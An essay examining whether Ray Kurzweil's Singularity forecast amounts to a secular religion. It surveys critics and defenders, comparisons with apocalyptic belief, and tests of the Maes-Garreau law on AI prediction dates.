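# Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity a secular religion? The criticism and the replies

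## What does Kurzweil predict, and who called it a religion?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, uses "the Singularity" to mean a period around 2045 when technological change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He then expects people to merge with far greater machine intelligence and to escape ageing along the way. Singularitarianism is the belief that this will happen, together with the outlook and way of life that some people build on it. Critics have long called it a secular religion, meaning a belief system without a traditional god that has the structure of a religion or serves the same purposes for its believers. Their favourite label is "the rapture for nerds", a joke that reached many engineers in June 2008, when IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the electrical engineers' professional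 association, ran a special report on the Singularity. Kurzweil replies that his forecasts rest on measured trends, not faith.

### The forecast and its dates

Kurzweil began as an engineer. He built the first reading machine for the blind and a line of music synthesisers in the 1970s and 80s, and went to work on AI at Google in 2012, as Hopewell (2026) recounts in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*. According to The New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he began tracking trends in computing to avoid wasting time on products that no hardware would be able to run. This led to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next.

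In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a basic version of the Turing test, meaning that a person exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a human being. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added a date for the Singularity, 2045, and divided the history of the universe into six epochs. The first begins with the formation of atoms after the Big Bang. Human and machine intelligence begin to merge in the fifth, and intelligence spreads through the cosmos in the sixth, which Kurzweil titles "The Universe Wakes Up". *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is mostly a progress report on the same scheme.

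MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) summarises a lecture Kurzweil gave at his old university on how the merger would work. He said that in the 2030s molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through the capillaries and connect it to the cloud, and that by 2045 human intelligence would have expanded "a millionfold".

Kurzweil predicts two routes to indefinite life. The first is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year a person lives. Hopewell writes that it currently adds a few months. The second is uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil looks forward to a time when "our brains are backed up" digitally and biological failings no longer cut lives short. He does not promise literal immortality; Gefen (2026) notes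 in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that, in Kurzweil's account, people would still die from accidents, violence and infections.

Kurzweil still stands by his two main dates, 2029 and 2045. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he said that 2029 was "now starting to look like a conservative view" and kept 2045. He recalled that when he first published the 2029 date, experts at a Stanford conference agreed that the prediction would come true but thought it would take a century. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia* that he was holding to both years. The criterion for success in 2029 is less settled. The 1999 prediction, as The New Republic's reviewer describes it, concerned a conversational test, while the Science Focus interview concerned artificial general intelligence, a system that matches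 or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A machine could pass the conversational test without having general intelligence.

Kurzweil has moved his date for longevity escape velocity. In the 2024 book he wrote that the most diligent people would reach it "by around 2030"; in the MIT lecture and in interviews this year, he has put it at about 2032. The revision is small, and the new date falls within the range of 2029 to 2035 he had given Science Focus. But he still puts escape velocity six years away, as he did in 2024.

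### A phrase from a novel

Some Protestants believe in the Rapture, an event in which Christ will suddenly take believers up to heaven before the end of the world. Everyone else will stay behind to face what follows.

David Langford's "Singularity" entry in the SF Encyclopedia traces the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 science-fiction novel by Ken MacLeod. Pawel Frelik, writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, also credits MacLeod with the first use and calls the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic".

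Critics who use the phrase to dismiss the Singularity have taken it from a book in which the Singularity happens more or less as its believers said it would. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a science-fiction newsgroup, pointed out that the nerds in the book are right, since they get their Rapture and the uploaded minds are conscious, "not zombie programs". Another reader, Peter Tillman, replied that they stay conscious only until the heroine wipes them out. Sullivan answered that the minds she destroys are the newly sane descendants of the original uploads, which had gone mad and fallen into Jupiter. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, was unsure whether the heroine was humanity's saviour, "the biggest mass-murderer in history", or both. That question arises only if the uploads really were people.

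### The special report of June 2008

In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum executive editor Glenn Zorpette explained why the magazine had taken up the subject. He was exasperated that the science press kept printing "respectful and essentially credulous articles" about mind uploading and organ repair by nanomachines. Editors accepted these articles, he said, because the people making the claims had impressive records, usually in fields other than neuroscience or biology. "This has all gone on too long," he wrote. He also thought the subject deserved a better debate than one that was "too rarely a real argument" and dwelt too much on avoiding death.

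The editors therefore invited people whose work was relevant to the idea and who, with a few exceptions, had neither endorsed nor rejected it publicly. The science journalist John Horgan, who wrote *The Undiscovered Mind*, covered consciousness, as did the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. Rodney Brooks of MIT wrote about machine intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about economics. Sally Adee, an intern at the magazine, reported on a project to map the human brain. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold each examined part of the vision and found it short-sighted. The final piece was by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" had launched the modern movement. Kurzweil did not contribute an essay, but Tekla Perry quoted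 him at length in a joint profile of him and the MIT physicist Neil Gershenfeld.

Zorpette gave his own verdict ahead of his contributors' articles. He wrote of the "creed" of the singularitarians, remarked that they conveniently date the great advances within their own lifetimes, and complained of "gaping, take-my-word-for-it extrapolations" and a poor grasp of neuroscience. As to why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, he answered, "Because we all know it's wrong". That answer is not an argument, and the articles that followed had to supply one.

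Horgan's criticism was the one people quoted. In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), he argued that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes perception, memory and thought, so talk of uploading is wildly premature. He concluded that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", which became the standard wording of the criticism that it is a religion. He credited MacLeod with the joke about nerds, and called such yearning for transcendence "all too understandable" but a distraction from real problems that scientists and engineers should be solving. Within weeks, the blog The Dish reprinted the passage in its post *The Singularity*.

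The standfirst of *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) is equally blunt, calling the story of the Singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple "and wrong". But the issue included conflicting views, and the differences matter because they concern points that the word "religion" obscures.

Vinge defended the idea outright. He had said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, and in the special report *The Singularity* (2008) he stood by that, barring catastrophe. By Singularity he meant something narrower than Kurzweil does: the arrival of intelligence greater than human. He listed five routes to it:

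- superhuman AI in computers
- people made smarter through their interfaces with computers
- direct biomedical improvement of the brain
- humanity and its networks together amounting to a superhuman being
- a worldwide mesh of embedded microprocessors that does the same

None of Vinge's five routes to the Singularity requires anyone to live for ever. Vinge agreed with Nordmann that anyone who turns trends into flat predictions invites embarrassment. He also accepted that the AI route could fail if thought is not computation, a possibility Brooks had raised. Yet he expected the change, if it came, to be abrupt. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him imagining an experiment that transforms the world "in just a matter of hours".

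Brooks disputed little about the Singularity in principle except its suddenness. He argued that people are machines, so engineers should eventually be able to build a machine with human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. It would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He said this might take ten years or a hundred, and doubted that it would happen before 2030. He expected people and robots to grow more alike gradually. He also thought a merger of the two was more likely than a separate superhuman intelligence, which put him closer to Kurzweil than to Horgan on that point.

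Koch and Tononi (2008) wrote of artificial consciousness, "We think it will—eventually", though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios describe. Zorpette agreed, calling the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and the creation of a conscious machine "a matter of time". But he disputed the timetable and the hope that uploading would arrive soon enough to save people now living.

The magazine also collected short verdicts from well-known technologists and scholars, which varied widely. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming Singularity. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel whose observation about the growth of computer chips underlies much of the optimism, called himself a sceptic but said he did not know why he felt that way. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies the computer modelling of thought, said it might happen, but not for a couple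 of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, a founder of Palm Computing, expected machines more intelligent than people but no runaway growth. John Casti, who builds simulations of human systems, judged the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and questioned only the time frame. Given this range of views, the comparison to religion in Zorpette's and Horgan's contributions cannot be taken as the engineering profession's finding.

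The camps were civil enough to appear on the same conference programme. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Horgan, Zorpette, Vinge and Kurzweil as speakers.

Horgan widened his attack to biotechnology in Newsweek with *Science Cult* (2009) and returned to the brain in a 2010 Scientific American blog post, "Artificial brains are imminent… not!" In 2016 he republished an updated version of his original article in Scientific American as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, with its verdict about religion unchanged. Others have since taken up the theme in more academic work. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, reads the Singularity as a "cybercultural myth" that updates older religious ideas of salvation.

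### Three charges in one word

Critics who call the Singularity a religion usually make at least one of three charges, and Zorpette made all three in a few paragraphs. The charge of resemblance is that the vision is built like religious belief about the end of the world, with a coming break in history, a transformed humanity and a life beyond death. The charge of motive, or wish-fulfilment, is that people believe the forecast because they want it to be true, above all because they fear dying. The charge of missing evidence is that the forecast claims more than the facts support.

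Only the last of these bears directly on whether Kurzweil is right. A forecast can resemble the Rapture in every detail and still come true, as one does in MacLeod's novel. A person's motive for believing a forecast does not refute it either. A patient who longs for a cure may be right that one is coming. Calling the belief false because of the longing is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from or why someone holds it.

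Weak evidence doesn't make a prediction a religion. Pinker's examples of futures that never arrived were domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. The evidence for those was poor, but nobody took them for a gospel or hoped that they would abolish death. A prediction with excellent evidence could still serve some of its believers as a religion, if they organised their lives and hopes around it.

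The charges overlap when the public evidence runs out, because readers then have to rely on the forecaster's judgement, and it matters whether he badly wants a particular answer. How much it matters depends on the claim. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI, a merger of humans and AI through devices in the brain, the defeat of ageing, and mind uploading, and he gives a date for each. Zorpette, for example, thought conscious machines were almost certain but considered everlasting life by mid-century absurd.

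## How closely does the vision resemble religious belief about the end of the world?

Scholars of religion have taken the comparison between the Singularity and the Rapture further than the usual joke. Above all, Robert Geraci gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to popular writing on AI that shares the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Such belief is a form of eschatology, a doctrine about the final destiny of humanity and the world. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) bases its account of this belief on ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation and the letters of Paul. In these texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, then set up a perfect kingdom whose inhabitants will have glorified, angelic bodies.

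Geraci's main modern texts are two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued for uploading before Kurzweil did, and Kurzweil's books of 1999 and 2005. He treats the two men as one school, so it is worth checking how much of his evidence for each feature comes from Kurzweil.

### Geraci's four features

Geraci's definition has four parts: a dualistic view of the world, a feeling of alienation that aggravates this dualism, a transcendent new world that ends it, and purified bodies for the people who live there.

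The ancient dualism is between good and evil. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) says the modern one is between mind and body, with matching divisions between machine and biology and between software and hardware. Kurzweil does write this way, holding that the matter in our bodies turns over quickly while the pattern persists, and that a good enough copy of the pattern would be as good as the original person. But he rejects the dualist label. *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) collects religious passages from his books, and in one of them he writes that transcendence doesn't require an "ornate dualist view" that puts the spiritual outside this world. He also doesn't think the body is wicked, only that it is slow, forgets and wears out. The first feature, dualism, therefore fits him only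 without the war between good and evil, which is most of the story in Revelation.

The alienation is also milder than Geraci suggests. Kurzweil does complain about the limits of biological bodies and brains, and he promises that the Singularity will let us transcend them. But the bleakest line Geraci cites, about the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" in death, is Moravec's. The ancient writers thought that the present age was ruled by evil and that only God could end it, whereas Kurzweil thinks history has been going the right way since the first atoms formed.

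The new world is a much better match. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe until its "dumb" matter becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". If matter itself could think, the division between mind and matter would end, as Geraci's third feature requires. Geraci adds that the new life will be lived in cyberspace, which matches less closely because Kurzweil's people don't leave the physical world behind. In a passage of the 2005 book that Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) quotes in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, people made of software live on the web but project bodies whenever they want them, including physical ones built from swarms of tiny robots.

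Paul promised believers imperishable bodies, and Kurzweil promises ageless ones that are "morphable projections of our intelligence". But in the ancient texts people need new bodies because sin has tainted the old ones, whereas nobody in Kurzweil's future has to repent or face a last judgement. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, finds something like a last judgement elsewhere in the movement. Most Singularitarians, he writes, expect that they and other "well-wired" people will be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. Moravec imagines that slower minds may be eaten for their materials. Hughes singles out Kurzweil as unusually optimistic about the average person's prospects.

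Geraci also writes that Apocalyptic AI is the result of apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture, and that it borrows its worldview from them. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests once blessed new factory robots and where, he argues, Buddhist and Shinto ideas helped people to welcome robots into ordinary life. This suggests that a religious background affects what people hope for from machines, but it doesn't show where Kurzweil got his ideas. Hughes finds the same hopes far outside the Jewish and Christian traditions. Gilgamesh goes looking for immortality, and a Buddhist text foretells a kingdom without war or want in which people live to be 80,000. The likeness may therefore exist because people who think hard about a perfect future tend to imagine the same things.

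### Two timetables

Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, compared Kurzweil with modern believers instead of ancient ones. He found the closest match in Hal Lindsey, the American evangelical who wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) with Carole Carlson. Lindsey started from Jesus's saying that "this generation" would not pass away before the end came. He took "this generation" to mean the one that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948, and concluded that the end could come within about forty years of that date.

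Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, sets out the stages that each man expects:

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Already under way | Political crises in the Middle East | Accelerating progress in computing and AI |
| Next | The Rapture, in which believers rise to meet Christ and receive new bodies | Uploading, which lets people live on indefinitely |
| Then | Seven years of tribulation, calm at first and then catastrophic | The Singularity, after which intelligence saturates the matter around it |
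| Later | Christ returns and reigns for a thousand years | Possibly, the superintelligence of one region leaves the universe altogether |
| At the end | God takes the atoms apart and makes a new heaven and earth | The whole universe becomes intelligent and creates others |

Cole-Turner finds that the two men agree that the changes will come within a generation and in distinct stages, and that we can know the stages in advance. He also says that a superintelligence leaving the universe is oddly like the Rapture, though Kurzweil took the idea of such a departure from the futurist John Smart and offers it as speculation.

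These similarities prove less than the table might suggest, because a government's plan to eliminate carbon emissions also has a deadline within a generation and stages published in advance. The stages also differ a good deal. Kurzweil's sequence has no tribulation, Antichrist or final revolt. Both men differ from ordinary planners in scale, since each expects the fundamental order of nature to change. Each also describes the steps in a detail that Cole-Turner finds in very few other writers.

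Cole-Turner sees the main difference in the human role. In Lindsey's account, people barely understand what is happening, and technology only makes it worse. In Kurzweil's, technology brings the Singularity about. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this, because once the Singularity arrives, a superhuman intelligence takes over and the direct human role recedes. That is a fair point, but people will have built that intelligence and, if Kurzweil is right about the merger, will be part of it, whereas Lindsey's believers neither build God nor become part of him.

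Lindsey and Kurzweil both set a deadline of forty years, and earlier predictions of this kind have failed. Lindsey's deadline passed in about 1988, while Kurzweil's is 2045, forty years after the book in which he announced it. Cole-Turner points out that the first Christians also expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and that when this didn't happen they revised their predictions and kept their faith. He leaves open whether believers in the Singularity will have to do the same.

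### Destiny and progress

The computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had made a more political version of the comparison years earlier. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The first five include the ideas that people are no more than patterns of information and that faster chips will make information systems better as well as bigger. The sixth, which he called the eschatology, is that biology and physics will merge with computer science, matter will become as changeable as software, and human life as we know it will end at some moment, "maybe in about the year 2020". He attributed such scenarios to Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler.

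In his last paragraph, Lanier wrote that Marxism's greatest crime was its claim to be the only complete way of understanding life, and that cybernetic eschatology shares "a doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies. He also expected huge and sudden changes, but he objected that people who treat technology as if it ran itself stop taking responsibility for what they do with it.

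Lanier can find much in Kurzweil's writing to support his charge. Hughes compares Kurzweil's insistence that the trends have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions with the way prophetic history unfolds without human help. A confident forecast doesn't have to imply a belief in destiny, since a demographer can predict that a population will age without thinking that it was meant to. But Kurzweil also writes that it is "the destiny of the universe" to become saturated with our intelligence, and Lanier's charge is justified on this point because no graph of computer prices could show that.

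The comparison fits less well with Kurzweil's view of what people should do. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, distinguishes blind faith that everything will turn out well from practical faith that people can work towards a good outcome by reducing the risks. He puts Kurzweil in the practical group. Someone can believe the Singularity is inevitable and still think a good outcome will take work.

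Lanier's comparison with Marxism raises the wider problem that many modern ideas have religious ancestors. Hughes is a transhumanist, meaning that he wants people to overcome their biological limits with technology. He says it is "not novel" to read Enlightenment ideas of progress as Christian eschatology in secular form, and cites scholars who did so as early as 1932. In *New Atlantis* (1626), Francis Bacon imagined scientists working on "the prolongation of life" and the slowing of old age. Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin all thought that people might eventually conquer death. An essay in The New York Review of Books treats the scientist J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, as a precursor of Kurzweil. Bernal took the title of his book on the human future, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, from religious language, and wondered whether humanity might end up turning entirely into light.

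Kurzweil's vision has religious origins, but so does much of modern medicine. Descending from a religious hope doesn't make the vision a religion, just as it didn't make Bacon's science one. These origins explain only why the vision feels familiar.

### Kurzweil's new religion

Kurzweil himself uses religious language. He called one of his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Geraci notes that in it Kurzweil describes the work as a "spiritual quest". Geraci thinks commentators overlook how openly Kurzweil and Moravec make their spiritual claims.

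The most quoted passage comes from a dialogue in *The Singularity Is Near* in which Kurzweil, speaking as himself, tells Bill Gates, "Yes, well, we need a new religion." He says the old religions had to rationalise death because until now people could do little else about it. The new one would keep two principles: respect for human consciousness, from traditional religion, and the importance of knowledge, from the arts and sciences. On whether it would have a God, he says, "Not yet, but there will be." He says the universe will wake up once intelligence has filled its matter and energy, and that this is as close to God as he can imagine. He gave the same answer, "not yet", in the documentary *Transcendent Man*.

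The passage is partly playful. Hughes points out that the same book contains a tongue-in-cheek picture of Kurzweil as a street prophet announcing the end times. The two principles are so mild that most atheists could accept them, and the passage contains no call to pray or obey. Kurzweil's idea of God is harder to dismiss as a joke, because it is a claim about the purpose of the cosmos. In another passage that Cannon reproduces, he writes that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God", gaining in knowledge, beauty and love without ever becoming infinite. Unlike the creator whom Christians and Jews worship, this God would emerge from the universe. Cole-Turner calls the view a highly revised form of theism, in which God is as much an effect of the universe as its cause.

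Cannon, who leads a group of Mormon transhumanists, is delighted by the resemblance. He takes it as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying, and he attributes Kurzweil's fame as a thinker to his use of religious language. But according to Hughes, most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison with religion.

### Is it a cult?

A religion also needs people who practise it together. Horgan called the movement a cult and likened its conference, the Singularity Summit, to a revival meeting. Lanier called the Singularity "a new religion – and a particularly kooky one" in David Kushner's profile of Kurzweil, *When Humans & Machines Merge*. Defenders reply that this is ridicule, not argument, and they are right that it has no bearing on whether machines will match people by 2029. But "cult" also describes how a group behaves, so one can check whether the word fits the movement.

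Tirosh-Samuelson, who makes the most careful case for the resemblance, calls transhumanism a "secularist faith" because it turns religious goals such as immortality into secular ones and treats technology as a means of salvation. Transhumanists seek transcendence through machines rather than through the prayer, ritual and moral discipline of older religions. She draws on Amarnath Amarasingam, who argued in 2008 that futurology is a new religious movement, with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, a mystique and "a fairly complete vision of salvation". She also says Kurzweil cultivates a personal cult like that of any spiritual guru.

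The comparison has some basis. Kurzweil's books served as textbooks at Singularity University, the school he co-founded in California, and Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked supporters to message friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first of every month, because it believed greater awareness would bring the Singularity sooner.

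Still, very little of this looks like a cult up close. Tirosh-Samuelson gives no examples of what Kurzweil's followers do for their guru, and she writes that transhumanism will "eventually" develop its own rituals, implying that it had hardly any in 2012. The school taught finance, law and energy systems alongside AI. *Popular Science* visited and found its students ambitious but "stunningly sane". The wider movement had rival factions that fought over the board of its main association. In 2008 the Summit's organisers invited their critics to speak at the annual conference, which cults don't usually do.

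### What the resemblance can prove

Hughes found a list on Wikipedia of the differences Singularitarians see between the Singularity and the Rapture. They claim, among other things, that the Singularity would be a natural event with human causes, that they have evidence for it, and that it involves no revenge on unbelievers. The absence of a supernatural agent is a real difference, since in Kurzweil's account the universe wakes up because people and machines have reorganised its matter. The role of human effort is another, although Kurzweil's talk of destiny weakens that contrast.

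Dated predictions are a less reliable sign of science than defenders suppose, because Lindsey also gave a rough date that anyone could check. A better sign is whether a forecaster says in advance what would count as failure and accepts it if it comes. The public can at least check Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 well before the Singularity, which is due sixteen years later.

Tirosh-Samuelson says that whether Kurzweil's vision is a religion depends on what the word means. If a religion must have supernatural beings, prayer and ritual, the vision is not one. Geraci uses a broader definition from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Kurzweil's vision plainly fits that definition. The communist hope of creating a new kind of man and racist movements that call other people subhuman fit it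 too, though a party that wants lower taxes probably does not. Cannon favours a dictionary definition that covers faith in any pursuit of supreme importance, which would include some football supporters and almost every committed political movement.

We learn little about Kurzweil in particular from a definition wide enough to cover all of these. Identifying the religious hopes he shares is more informative. Most political movements promise their members a better society after they are dead, whereas Kurzweil promises that people now living may never have to die of old age and that the universe will become something like a god. Few secular thinkers promise both, and the comparison with eschatology is useful because it draws attention to these two promises.

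Recent writers still make the comparison. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) cites Geraci and describes a dream of technology that mends a broken world and frees the mind from the body. Thelot traces this dream from Moravec and Kurzweil to their "more contemporary emissaries". *Immortality through AI* (2025) uses Islamic philosophy to criticise Kurzweil's ideas of consciousness and selfhood. This criticism can be more damaging than calling his vision a religion, because if a copied pattern isn't the same person, uploading wouldn't let anyone survive death.

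Geraci wants people to notice the forecast's influence, which he says matters "regardless of whether a singularity ever occurs". Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and in 2007 a report from its Joint Economic Committee cited him and discussed the Singularity. Politicians who spend money on a vision of the future should know what kind of vision it is. Geraci does not use the resemblance to religious belief to argue that the forecast is false. Kurzweil's books would be equally apocalyptic whether or not a human-level machine arrived in 2029, as he predicts.

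## Is the forecast a wish to escape death?

Many critics of the Singularity say the forecast resembles the Rapture because its believers are afraid of dying and have picked dates that will save them, though a forecast could resemble the Rapture for other reasons.

### The argument from convenient dates

Zorpette put this charge at the front of the 2008 special report. In his introduction for IEEE Spectrum, he reminded readers how long people have yearned to escape death, then argued roughly as follows:

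1. Believers in the Singularity want to live for ever.
2. The Singularity can save them only if it comes before they die.
3. They predict that it will.
4. Their dates therefore come from the wish and not from the evidence.

He put most weight on the third step. He wrote that the believers gave themselves away "most of all" by their readiness to predict fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short" that it offered them everlasting life. People obsessed with their own mortality, he argued, would have no use for a computer that became conscious 400 years from now and would want one within 25 years at most.

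The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps, because people would also predict early dates if the technology really were close. We need to appeal to a wish to escape death only if the evidence doesn't explain the dates. Zorpette thought it didn't, because he believed the timetable "grossly overestimates the speed of technical progress". His claim about motive therefore depends on his claim about the evidence and can't be used to support it.

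The first step is also true of many people who don't believe the forecast. Horgan opened *The Consciousness Conundrum* with his grey hair and trick knee, and said that he "would love to believe" the Singularity was near. He wrote "Sounds good to me!" about living happily for ever in cyberspace. A year later, in a passage that Zimmer quotes in *Can You Live Forever?*, he admitted that part of him enjoyed such visions, while "the grown-up, responsible part" worried that smart people took them seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that if he could free the world from loneliness, disease and death by pressing a button, he would probably hesitate for about five seconds. Neither man expected the Singularity to arrive on Kurzweil's schedule, so the wish to escape death is not enough on its own to make someone believe the forecast, though it may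 sway people who are undecided.

### What Kurzweil has said about death

Critics who apply the charge to Kurzweil himself can cite many of his own statements. The documentary *Transcendent Man* opens with him contemplating death. He describes "a profoundly sad, lonely feeling" that he finds unbearable, and says he escapes it by reminding himself that he isn't going to die. Skepticblog's *The Immortalist* (2011) took this remark and a scene at his father's grave as signs of "a man tormented".

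Kurzweil's father, a composer and conductor, died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers, and hopes to recreate him in software. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of his ideas, describes the plan. An AI would create a program Kurzweil could talk to, using the papers, DNA from around his father's grave, and memories that tiny robots had collected from Kurzweil's own brain. He accepts that one can argue philosophically that the program would not be his father, but claims it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive.

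Kurzweil also intends to "live long enough to live forever". Lyons (2009) reported in the Newsweek profile *I, Robot* that Kurzweil took 150 supplements a day and had arranged for his body to be preserved in liquid nitrogen if he died too soon, until technology could revive him. In Big Think's *The Top 3 Supplements for Surviving the Singularity*, Kurzweil called the pills "very conservative" because he thought there was a lot of evidence for everything he did.

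The pills and the liquid nitrogen are weak evidence for the charge. Anyone who thought ageing would soon be curable would try hard to stay alive until then, whatever their reason for thinking so. The remarks about his father are more relevant, because Kurzweil says his father's death started his interest in what future technology could do. But they don't explain how he arrived at the dates 2029 and 2045.

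*The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, Scientific American's review of the film, complains that nobody on screen asks whether the loss bears on Kurzweil's certainty that the Singularity will come in his lifetime. The question is fair, but an edited film is a poor place to look for the answer. The camera lingers on his sad face during a radio phone-in, and after a screening in New York someone asked him why it hurt when people called him a crackpot. He replied that the film hadn't shown his actual reaction.

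Kurzweil also denies being certain. When Lyons wrote that Kurzweil was "100 percent sure" he would live for ever, Kurzweil wrote to Newsweek that he had claimed only a good chance, and that it was "by no means certain" because he could get an untreatable disease tomorrow.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Researchers can test the claim about convenient dates by comparing when people expect a technology to arrive with when they can expect to die. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab did so for a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every person. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

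In 2007, Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine turned her observation into a general law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology are due to come true by the Maes-Garreau point, the latest date at which the person who made the prediction could still be alive.

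Kelly's law is looser than Maes's claim. She found dates bunched at the end of the forecaster's life, whereas his law requires only that they fall before death, which is easy for a young forecaster. His own evidence still falls short, because only half of the Singularity predictions he could find fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone reached 100. Kelly also suggested a cause other than the fear of death: people find it hard to picture the world after they have gone, so they forecast what they can imagine. He admitted that he too hopes to live for ever.

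Kurzweil was born in 1948, and whether his predicted dates fall within his lifetime depends heavily on the lifespan one assumes. The table compares his current dates with lifespans of 70 years (Maes's figure), 100 years (Kelly's), and 80 years as a middle figure.

| Predicted event | His age | If he lived to 70 | If he lived to 80 | If he lived to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, 2029 | 81 | 11 years too late | 1 year too late | 19 years to spare |
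| Longevity escape velocity, about 2032 | 84 | 14 years too late | 4 years too late | 16 years to spare |
| The Singularity, 2045 | 97 | 27 years too late | 17 years too late | 3 years to spare |

Kurzweil doesn't fit the law by Maes's measure, and at 78 he has already outlived the lifespan it assumes. With a lifespan of 80, the first two dates fall suspiciously close to his expected death, and with 100 the third one does. A critic who chooses the lifespan after seeing the dates will usually find a match, so one person's forecasts can't confirm the law.

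The date for escape velocity matters most to the charge, because reaching it would keep Kurzweil alive until 2045. That date has slipped. In 2009, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. But his date for human-level AI hasn't moved since 1999. This pattern fits the charge, but it would also appear if medicine had advanced more slowly than computing.

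### Testing the law

A proper test needs many forecasters and a rule fixed in advance. The best-known attempt is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. In 55 cases they could estimate the predictor's year of death, and they measured the gap between that year and the predicted one. If the law held in Maes's form, most of the gaps would be close to zero.

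Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The blog post *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier analysis of the data, had found 6 out of 37. Some matches will also be coincidences. A sixty-year-old who says "twenty years" names a date near the end of an average life, even if they weren't thinking about death.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different suspicion, that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away. About a third of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. One proposed explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but can't embarrass them during their career. That motive would also be selfish, but unrelated to living for ever. Kurzweil doesn't fit the pattern, since he first announced 2029 thirty years ahead and 2045 forty years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence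 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites the pattern, with a warning that the dataset is limited.

The data came from the Singularity Institute, which ran the Singularity Summit and, as Zimmer notes, had Kurzweil as a director. Its researchers had some interest in clearing forecasters of the charge, but the paper is unflattering to forecasters, and outsiders could check the data. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, did so and found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, which spoiled their comparison of experts with non-experts. They accepted the correction, which doesn't affect the test of lifespans.

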